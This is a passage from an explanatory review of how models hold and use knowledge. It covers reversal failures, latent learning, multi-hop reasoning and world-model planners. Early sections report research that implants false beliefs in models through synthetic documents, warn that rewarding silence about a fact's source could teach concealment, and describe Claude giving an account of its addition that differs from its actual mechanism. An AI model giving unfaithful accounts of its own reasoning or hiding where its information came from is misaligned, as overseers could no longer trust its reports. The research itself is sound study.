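| 40,000 documents | Good, except for absurd facts | Good for most facts | Good on ordinary probes, and on stricter ones for the most plausible facts |

Direct editing often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others. This fits the earlier section's doubts about such edits, since an edit can change how the model completes "the best temperature for a cake is" without changing what it writes about ovens. The documents probably worked better because they presented the fact in many settings. In a separate comparison, models generalised less well from paraphrases of a single description than from varied documents.

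Longer reasoning didn't help models recover the truth. The researchers gave several false facts to Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and asked it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) made almost no difference. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

But the documents did not always produce a consistent belief. One model was trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the cube in physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text containing the same claim, it correctly identified the claim as false.

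The ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated the two. They found one that identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones, such as made-up news from after the model's training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the identified facts, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that instead.

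### False facts in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that a model easily abandons a fact it has only read in its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the tags at the start, and tested it on facts it had never seen.

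One false fact was that New York City is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada. The researchers asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted an answer as belief only if it fitted the false fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. The original model's answers met this standard 9% of the time on simple questions. It often went along with a false fact but nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

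The trained model was still easier to argue out of a fact than a model trained on thousands of documents about that fact alone. For example, it abandoned the fact more often when a user wrote that reliable sources say the opposite. The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model by translating activations from its middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the trained model they came up no more often for false facts than for true ones.

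The measure is open to question, because someone can name the source of a claim and still believe it. A child who says "Mum told me that cats chase string" may believe it completely. Sutradhar and Roger want more than belief: they want the model to treat the fact as something it already knew. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tags. They point out that this could teach it to hide the source without changing what it believes.

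A model can also carry new information from its prompt without using it, to borrow Baker and colleagues' terms. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings in the prompt. Models with downloadable weights sometimes encoded these meanings in their activations but had difficulty applying them. The best reasoning models available at the time were also unreliable at using new patterns from the prompt.

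### Using a rule without stating it, and stating one without using it

If a model used one piece of knowledge both to state a rule and to apply it, the two abilities should succeed and fail together. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) tested this in *An Incomplete Loop* with functions of the form ax + b. A model might see that −10 gives −213, 9 gives 167 and 4 gives 67, and have to predict the output for 15. Raising the input from 4 to 9 raises the output by 100, or 20 per unit, so the function is 20x − 13 and the answer is 287.

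GPT-4-turbo predicted the right output 30% of the time from examples alone, and 96% of the time when the prompt stated the function. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between stating the right function and predicting the right output from examples was 0.0013. Whether it could state the function was therefore practically no help in judging whether it would predict the output correctly.

Models showed the opposite failure when translating an invented language in which, for example, "lug" means blue. GPT-4-turbo and a small Llama model translated better with rules they had worked out themselves, some of them wrong, than with the correct rules a researcher had written. Newer models may connect the two abilities better. GPT-4-turbo stated the right function so consistently that the researchers could not repeat the correlation for it.

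Newer models can still describe a strategy and fail to carry it out. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave two OpenAI models problems about shops that compete on price and location. In three of the problems, a model had to infer hidden information, such as a rival's costs, from the results of the competition. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of 27 answers but never carried it out correctly. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, identified it in 10 and carried it out in 5. GPT-4.1-mini is a little like Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim but still played badly, though its failures may come more from weak calculation than from difficulty turning words into action.

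Singh reports that GPT-5-mini closed the gap between identifying the right principle and carrying it out when it had to state its principles, then make predictions and then decide. Under these instructions, it identified the right principle in seven of 27 answers and carried it out in seven. But in four answers it identified the principle without carrying it out, so it must have carried it out in about four others without stating it properly.

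A model can give a correct answer and then explain it with a valid method that it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

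The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add because its training rewarded correct sums. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the way it adds. In the model that preferred gambles, by contrast, the description and the behaviour apparently came from the same change. Claude's answer is the one the school method would give, but a different mechanism produced it, and the researchers could discover this only by looking inside the model.

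## Reasoning with knowledge held in parameters

A network can use a fact well in the task where it learned it, yet fail when a question needs the same fact in another form. Philosophers were arguing about a related weakness in neural networks decades before large language models existed.

### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor's point about dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs became part of an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. He and Zenon Pylyshyn made the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), and they called the ability to think both thoughts systematicity. The argument has three steps:

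1. People who can think that the cat chases the dog can also think that the dog chases the cat.
2. Sentence-like thoughts would explain this. Both thoughts contain the same symbols for "cat", "dog" and "chases" in a different order, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. A network needs no such shared parts. It could have a unit for "the cat chases the dog" and none for "the dog chases the cat".

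Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network with both units. They objected that nothing about networks makes the two abilities occur together, so networks don't explain why they occur together in people. They added that if a network did contain reusable symbols, it would only be the hardware on which a language of thought runs.

Paul Smolensky replied that a distributed pattern can have parts without being a sentence. In his scheme, each thing and each role has its own list of numbers. Suppose the cat is (0.8, 0.6), the dog is (0.6, −0.8), the role of chaser is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of the one chased is (0.8, −0.6). To make the cat the chaser, we multiply each of the cat's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives four products. We do the same for the dog and its role, then add the two sets of products:

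the cat chases the dog: (0.96, 0.28, −0.28, 0.96)

the dog chases the cat: (1, 0, 0, −1)

The next layer can compute who is chasing, even though none of the four units stands for the cat or for the chaser. It multiplies the first two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results, then does the same with the last two. The first pattern gives (0.8, 0.6), which is the cat, and the second gives (0.6, −0.8), which is the dog. The same weights work for every thought of this form.

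Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the cat's pattern can't cause anything, because its own numbers don't appear among the four, whereas the word "cat" does appear in the sentence. This seems too strict, because the next layer responds reliably to whatever the cat's pattern contributed. Their better objection was that Smolensky had designed the scheme himself, so he had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why a mind would have to work that way.

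Later experiments tested whether training makes networks systematic. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" on its own and other verbs in many combinations, but the networks got only about 1% of new combinations with "jump" right. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks. The meanings of the words kept changing between tasks, and the input for each task included worked examples. This network got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right. An ordinary network can therefore learn to be highly systematic, but whether it does depends on its training, roughly as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument predicts. The successful network also had examples in its context, and networks are often less flexible with facts held only in their parameters.

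### The reversal curse

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on the sentence "X is Y's son". The model may be unable to say who X's parent is, although it answers easily when the sentence is in its context. So it can represent the relation in both directions, but may not be able to retrieve the fact from its parameters when the question reverses the relation.

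Berglund and colleagues gave this failure its name in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same effect with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent about 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The test with invented names is cleaner because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often GPT-4's training text had mentioned each pair in each order.

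The cause is what training rewards. A model that reads "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" has to predict "Abyssal Melodies", so training strengthens the link from the name to the work. That sentence does not train the model to predict the name from the work. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer, whose weights we can picture as a table with a column for each possible prompt and a row for each possible answer. Training on forward sentences fills the cells that link names to works. The cells that link works to names stay at zero, so every name gets the same score and the model can only guess.

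The logistic unit for cats and dogs also works in only one direction. It predicts how likely a given animal is to chase a moving string, but not which animal is chasing it. If half of the animals near the string are cats, the probability that an animal chasing it is a cat is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. Calculating this requires running the unit on both animals and combining the results with the share of cats, which the unit doesn't store.

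Models fail at reversal because of word order, not because they misunderstand what it means to reverse a relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated these two explanations in a controlled experiment. Models trained on facts in both orders became almost equally accurate in both directions. A fair test also has to use a valid reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence may not produce one. "Cats chase string" implies that string is something cats chase, but not that string chases cats.

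Other training methods reduce the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. One method lets the model look at the words on both sides of the gap. The other shows an ordinary left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with a gap, followed by the full sentence, which it has to predict. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one:

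| Test | Next-word training | Gaps, with words on both sides | Gaps, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The last two columns don't show which method is better, because the researchers used different models for the two methods in the second and third tests. When they never hid the name that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods on all three tests. A model therefore still had to practise predicting the name from the rest of the sentence.

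Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a single stored fact that both directions share, and found little sign of one. The activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and the researchers couldn't find a distinctive step from one to the other with a probe that used a weighted sum. The models seem to have stored the reversal as a second entry rather than storing one fact that covers both directions, though a more complicated link between the two entries is still possible.

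Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the curse to how transformers link different appearances of the same concept. A model may treat a name as one thing when reading it and another when giving it as an answer. Their alternative design predicts internal summaries, as V-JEPA does for video, and overcomes the curse without hiding words or adding reversed sentences.

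Current large models store most of the facts researchers ask about, and mainly fail at recalling them. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. These figures cover several kinds of question, but reasoning probably helps with reversals in particular. A model that can't recall a woman's son directly can list likely sons and recall each one's mother.

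### What rats learned without a reward

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure, which they describe using experiments on rats. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett put hungry rats through a maze once a day. Some found food from the first day and made fewer wrong turns as the days passed. Others found no food for the first six days and improved little. Soon after food appeared, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found it. They had apparently learned the layout before they had any use for it, which Blodgett called latent learning.

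Edward Tolman developed the idea of cognitive maps in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). In one kind of experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to where they had passed what they now needed.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks mostly lack this ability. They describe a learner that observes x, is given task t, and should output f(x, t). Suppose x also contains the answer to another task, t′, which the learner has mastered with other material. They claim that training on x with task t will not generally store f(x, t′) in a form the learner can use once x is gone. For a rat, x could be a walk through the maze, t finding the exit, and t′ finding the water.

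Their example is a model that has trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" together with the question of whom Plato taught. They predict these results:

| Question | Sentence in context | Sentence only in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

The model can still generalise in many other ways. It can answer the same kind of question about new people if the facts are in context, and it can learn simple associations between words.

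### Four tests of latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues trained models on four kinds of material and compared ordinary models with ones that could also reread relevant training examples. The researchers chose these examples and, in most tests, mixed them with irrelevant ones. They call this "oracle retrieval" because the model doesn't have to retrieve the relevant examples itself.

The first test used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into other symbols. Training included every codebook's full definition and practice at encoding messages, but the practice messages for some codebooks left out certain symbols. Afterwards, the ordinary model could reproduce the definitions of those symbols, and it could encode messages containing them if the definition was in context. Without the definition in context, it scored close to zero on those messages, but with retrieval it did very well.

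The second test, which Coda-Forno and colleagues later used, had 1,000 names and 20 simple invented relations. The model trained on all 20,000 facts in one direction and all but 200 of them in reverse. It recalled those 200 facts in the direction it had seen, but could hardly ever reverse them. Retrieval again solved most of the problem.

The third test used more natural text about 1,100 invented things and categories. Each question had 64 possible answers and required the model to rephrase a fact, reverse it, draw a two-step conclusion, or work out something's properties from its category alone. The ordinary model did fairly well when associations gave clues. For example, a model not trained on the fact that eagles have wings can still predict it because eagles resemble other birds. When the researchers removed most of these clues, both models did worse, and retrieval gave a clearer but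 still limited advantage.

The fourth test most closely resembled the rat experiments. An agent moved through a maze, saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and had to reach one of 20 objects. In each maze, 15 of the objects served as targets during training, while the agent passed the other five but never had to reach them. In one version, agents learned by trial and error in 3,072 mazes, and in another they learned to copy the best routes in 100 smaller mazes. Agents with retrieval reached the five new targets significantly more often than agents without it, but much less often than they reached familiar targets. Agents without retrieval still had some success, since exploring is sometimes enough to find an object.

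Training also required the agents to reproduce everything they saw, so they hadn't simply ignored the five objects. Irrelevant examples brought no real improvement on the reversals, so retrieval didn't help merely by giving the models more to read. But the models needed practice at using their context. After the researchers removed training documents that contained a fact and its reversal together, the score with retrieval dropped to about 12%. In a similar version of the codebook test, it was about 6%.

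Rereading the original episode helps because it puts the whole sentence or route in the context, where the model can use it for the current question, whereas the parameters hold the fact in a form that suits the task the model was practising. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that episodic memory, the memory of particular events, helps animals in the same way. Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for such memories, impaired latent learning in some experiments on rats but not in others.

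Oracle retrieval skips the difficult step of finding the right memory among millions. The alternative is to work out reversals and other consequences during training and add them to the data, but this requires guessing which questions will matter. The comparison with rats is also loose, because a rat put back in the maze can see where it is, while a model with no retrieved text has only the question.

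These results seem to conflict with the experiment on disguised cities, where GPT-3.5 did better when the examples were in its training data than when they were in its context. But the tasks were different. To identify a city, the model had to combine many noisy distances, which suits gradual changes to the parameters. Reversing a fact requires using one particular sentence in a new way.

### Separate associations and learned maps

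A network that stores facts as separate entries has to look them up one after another to connect them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this kind of storage associative memory. In the geometric memory mentioned earlier, items linked through several facts lie near each other, so one comparison can replace several look-ups.

Suppose a hall opens onto two corridors, one with rooms A1, A2 and A3 in a row and the other with B1, B2 and B3 in a row. A network has learned only which rooms are next to each other. If the cat is in A3, which room should we enter first from the hall to reach it?

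With associative memory, the network has to look up that A3 is next to A2, then that A2 is next to A1. In simplified form, each room has an arbitrary list of numbers, and a separate table of weights W records which rooms are next to each other. The score for a link between rooms u and v is uᵀWv, which is high only for neighbours.

With geometric memory, the table is unnecessary and the score is u · v, the sum of the products of the two rooms' corresponding numbers. If training has placed A1 at (0.9, 0.1), A3 at (0.8, 0.2) and B1 at (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.74 for A3 with A1 and 0.26 for A3 with B1, so the network can choose A1 in one step.

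Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this in late 2025 on much larger layouts of the same shape, with up to 50,000 points and in some cases paths of ten steps. The network memorised every link. For three-quarters of the paths, it also learned which first step from the centre led to the far end. They then gave it the far ends of the remaining paths and asked for the first step, without writing out any steps in between. It answered correctly up to 100% of the time.

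If the network had stored only separate associations, this should have been extremely hard to learn. It would have had to find the right chain of look-ups with no feedback on the intermediate steps, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the length of the path. Networks failed when the researchers fixed the lists of numbers so that the lists couldn't form a map. In the successful networks, the two ends of a path lay closer together than the ends of different paths. The same arrangement appeared in networks that had memorised links but never practised finding paths.

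In earlier experiments, networks trained the same way failed when they had to read a new layout of this shape from context, even a small one. So a fact in context isn't always easier to use than one held in parameters. A map seems to need many passes over the same links. On tiny layouts, separate associations formed after two training steps, but a map formed only after about 100.

It is still unclear why large networks form such maps when separate associations would fit the data equally well. The maps give approximate answers, can suggest links that don't exist, and may make it harder to change one fact without disturbing others. For large layouts, the researchers had to include each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. In its simplest form, the score is the same for u with v as for v with u, so it can show that the cat and the dog are connected but not which one is chasing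 the other.

### Chaining facts without written steps

Most chains of facts don't form a map from which a network can read the answer directly. To answer "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", a model must find the age first and then the element. Researchers call these steps hops. Writing down the age turns the second hop into an ordinary question, but a model that must answer immediately has to find and use the age within its activations.

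For a long time, language models were bad at reasoning with facts held in their parameters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could not combine two invented facts learned in further training, but sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the intermediate item correctly, but its later layers don't use it. Correct answers can also be hard to interpret because, as *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes, a model might take the steps one at a time or might have stored the combined relation directly.

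Models can also fail when the facts are in context. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave models three statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked them to complete "Bob was born in the year of". The models had up to 8 billion parameters and no training after the initial stage, and none reliably beat guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

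Larger models have improved a great deal. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions combining real facts that they probably hadn't seen together. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions. Those scores rose to 60% and 34% when a meaningless count from 1 to 300 followed the question, so extra room for computation helped even though it contained no useful words. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

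The same tests show that chaining facts can be much easier when they are in the context. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31% on the two-hop questions. But when Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. The tables also made the task simpler, because the model only had to match identical words.

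OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, can do more. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), gave it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 24 prompts, most of them newly written. One asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To find the inventor, the model had to start from Einstein's birth city, follow its longest river to a capital, and work out who that capital's airport is named after. Subramani then shortened the chain by starting further along:

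| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was small and informal, but another test had a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that on chained look-ups, Astra scored 100% with up to ten hops, and GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

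Astra's design may explain some of this. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If a fact about the river is stored in an early layer, an ordinary model that identifies the river in a later layer has already passed the fact, whereas a looped model can retrieve it on the next pass. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions press reports that Astra has such a design, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed.

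Looping alone isn't enough, at least in small models. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose intermediate item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two looped designs answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the intermediate item to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three variants answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When a model of this kind was trained on every word, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined. It could still recall both facts but got worse at the second hop.

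### What a written sentence adds

Suppose the network that predicts chases could also write "cats chase string" and read it back. With that sentence in context, the network could use it to answer questions its training never covered, such as which animal probably took the string.

It could also combine the sentence with others. If a neighbour writes that the animal under the sofa is a cat, concluding that it may chase string takes one step. A model that writes down each conclusion can read it back for the next step instead of holding the whole chain in its activations. Zhang and Chen's models got a similar benefit without writing anything, so the advantage may come partly from having the intermediate result in a familiar form.

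A reasoner with the sentence can negate it with one word. It can write "suppose cats don't chase string", work out that calling the cat would then be the better choice, and drop the supposition afterwards. The logistic unit has no part that means "not", and lowering its weights until it predicts no chase would erase what it had learned. Language models disregard a fact in their prompt more easily than one they learned in training, which is useful for reasoning from suppositions.

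Other people can check a sentence too. They can compare "cats chase string" with a hundred clips, ask where the claim came from, or point to a cat that ignores string. They can test the network's forecasts against the same clips, but they have to supply the general claim themselves, as with the logistic unit. They also learn little about the weights from checking the sentence, because a network can write down a correct rule and reach its answers another way, as Claude did with addition.

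## Planning with knowledge held in parameters

Suppose the two children and the robot arm have been using string to fetch the cat for weeks when a vet warns the family that swallowed string can kill a cat. They now have to keep the cat and the string apart. The cat still chases string just as eagerly, so only the goal has changed. How soon each learner adjusts depends on what it has stored.

### Habits and predictions

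A habit links a situation to an action, such as dangling the string when the cat is under the sofa. A prediction also includes the result, in this case that the cat will probably follow the string if it moves. Under the old goal, both lead to dangling the string. After the vet's warning, the prediction is still true and immediately useful, because anyone who expects the cat to chase string can work out that the string should go in a drawer. The habit contains nothing about results, so it will keep producing the same action until further training changes it.

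Both can come from the same recordings. Zhu treats them as different questions about one set of probabilities that covers actions and results together. Suppose 100 recordings show people trying to get a cat out from under a sofa. In 60 of them the person dangles a string, and the cat comes out 48 times. In the other 40 the person calls the cat, and it comes out 12 times. A network could learn three things from these recordings:

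- A policy that copies people predicts the action from the situation. It dangles the string 60% of the time.
- A forward model predicts the result from the action. It gives the cat an 80% chance of coming out for string and a 30% chance for calling.
- An inverse model predicts the action from the result. If the cat came out, there is an 80% chance that the person used string.

If the goal changed to keeping the cat under the sofa, as in the earlier example of the visiting dog, only the copying policy would still favour string. The inverse model would favour calling, because 28 of the 40 failures followed a call. But this result depends on how often people tried each method. If 90 people had used string and only 10 had called, with the same success rates, most failures would have followed string, and the inverse model would favour string instead.

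Habits can also break when the situation changes slightly. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that played Breakout well, a video game in which the player uses a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. Its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. The network had apparently learned only which movements went with which patterns of pixels, and nothing more general about paddles and balls.

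### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists use a changed-goal test on animals, called outcome devaluation. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then injected the rats with a drug that made them ill, some after eating the lever's pellets and others after eating the free ones. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to dislike the lever's pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

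The test had to omit the food, because if the lever had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned directly that pressing it now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine two facts learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were bad. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

Adams reported the following year that this finding depended on how much the rats had practiced. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he spoiled the reward, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Long practice had made pressing independent of its outcome. The child who has dangled string for years might likewise reach for it before she remembers the vet's warning, even though she knows what the cat will do.

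### How a planner uses predictions

The robot planner of Assran and colleagues, outlined earlier, relies on a forward model, so a new goal requires no new training. In more detail, it chooses each movement as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal as lists of numbers.
2. Draw 800 candidate movements at random.
3. Use the model to predict the list that each movement would lead to.
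4. Score each prediction by its distance from the goal's list, adding up the differences between corresponding numbers.
5. Draw new candidates close to the best ones, and repeat the scoring for ten rounds.
6. Carry out the resulting movement, take a new image and start again.

The planner can also score whole sequences of movements, of which it carries out only the first.

In this example of a changed goal, the first number in each list is how far the cat has come out, and the second is how close the string is to the cat. The old goal image shows the cat outside with the string in its paws, so its list is (1, 1). The new one shows the cat under the sofa and no string, so its list is (0, 0).

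| Action | Predicted result | Distance from old goal | Distance from new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug the string | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Leave it on the floor | (0.1, 0.6) | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Put it in a drawer | (0.1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The planner tugs the string under the old goal and puts it away under the new one. The predictions and weights are the same in both cases. In the real system, each image becomes about 360,000 numbers, none of which has a label such as "string".

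An image is a clumsy way to express the vet's warning, though. It can show a room without string, but not the rule that the cat must never swallow any. The planner also scores only the predicted end of a sequence, so it would accept a plan that trailed the string past the cat's mouth on the way to the drawer. Assran and colleagues say that it would often be more natural to express goals in language.

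### Robots that plan

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned by imitation from more than a million robot recordings and then from the full collection of recordings from which the planner's 62 hours came. These are average success rates over ten trials per task in each laboratory:

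| Task | V-JEPA 2's planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo receives an image of the goal and can respond to a different one, so it isn't a pure habit. The two systems also differ in their networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of planning. Planning helps only if the model's predictions are good and fast enough. In another test, the same planning method with a version of the video generator Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2's model, and never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it.

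For picking up and placing objects, V-JEPA 2's planner also relied on people to work out the main steps. The researchers supplied three images in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished task. Planning the whole task from one image is harder because errors build up when the model predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

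In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gave their planners only the final image. Their models learned from 15,000 hours of video of 12 kinds of robot, including about 6,700 hours with a record of the robots' actions. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% to lift one and 27% to pick one up and place it.

The researchers also tested two policies that take written instructions. π0.5, the better of the two at picking up and placing objects, succeeded at that task 53% of the time but never completed the task of lifting an object, which looks like the first half of the same job. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the instruction "lift" was rare in its training data. If so, the policy had learned useful movements but, as with a habit, could not apply them to a slightly different goal. The researchers warn against a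 direct comparison, since an instruction and an image give a robot different information.

In simulated kitchens, the models needed much more training to avoid a large obstacle than to move the arm to a position. Small models left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. Pushing an object towards a target took even more training. This order of difficulty fits the earlier evidence, including the Flip Test, that video networks have most trouble with how one object affects another.

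Planners may do better when they represent objects separately instead of dividing the image into patches. The planner in *Slot-JEPA* (2026) does this, and it succeeded in 86.1% of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1. But the V-JEPA 2.1 planner reached 58.3% with the new predictor and its original patches, so representing objects separately probably accounts for only part of the gain.

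Other successors divide a long task into stages. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues use one model to suggest nearby situations the agent could reach and another to find the movements that lead there. They report a 135% improvement over planning with a single model. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) adds practice on the robot, so the planner learns which stages its own movements can complete. In one task, where a cup blocked a drawer, V-JEPA 2's planner succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. The new planner moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12. Over six tasks, it succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before practice and 64 afterwards.

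### Training a policy inside a model

Searching through hundreds of movements before each action is slow. The Dreamer systems avoid this by using a learned model to train a policy in advance. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, the first program to learn from scratch to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of lessons. It needed up to 100 million steps of play to learn a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

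Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the play. Their Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed collection of recordings in three phases:

1. A network learns to predict how the game's images change after mouse and keyboard actions. Only a small share of the videos need a record of the actions.
2. The network also learns to copy the recorded actions for a given task and to predict the reward.
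3. Starting from recorded scenes, the policy chooses actions, the model generates their results, and the reward predictor scores them. Training then strengthens the actions that turned out better than expected.

The resulting agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds without playing during training. Getting one takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 also did better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from 100 times as much data.

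After training, Dreamer's policy acts without searching. Like a well-practised rat, it would therefore not change its behaviour after the vet's warning, and would keep dangling the string. But the model's predictions would still be accurate, so Dreamer's owners could retrain the policy inside the model, without a real cat, if they supplied a new way to score the results.

For this to work, the predictions must not depend on the goal. Hafner and colleagues designed their network so that information about the task reaches the policy but can't flow back into the predictions. Otherwise the model might predict that the cat will stay away from the string merely because the agent's task is to keep it away.

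### What MuZero's model can leave out

MuZero, which Google DeepMind published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules. It plans explicitly by applying Monte Carlo tree search to its model, which means it tries out possible sequences of moves and looks further along the promising ones (Bush, Chung et al., 2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*).

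MuZero's model is trained to predict only the immediate reward, the value of the position (the total reward to expect from there on), and which moves are worth searching. It doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like, and it can discard any information that doesn't help with those three predictions.

Suppose a system like MuZero earns 10 points when the cat comes out, and that dangling string and rattling a box of biscuits each work 80% of the time, so each action is worth 8 points on average. The model could represent both results with the same list of numbers, although the cat is chasing string in one case and looking for food in the other. The search would still choose well, but no part of the model would correspond to the rule that cats chase string.

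Such a model would be of little use after the vet's warning, because one of the two results is now dangerous and the model no longer distinguishes them. This is a possibility, not a finding about MuZero. The training doesn't prevent the model from representing cats and string separately, and it might if that improved its predictions of value in other situations.

### Plans in a network without a planner

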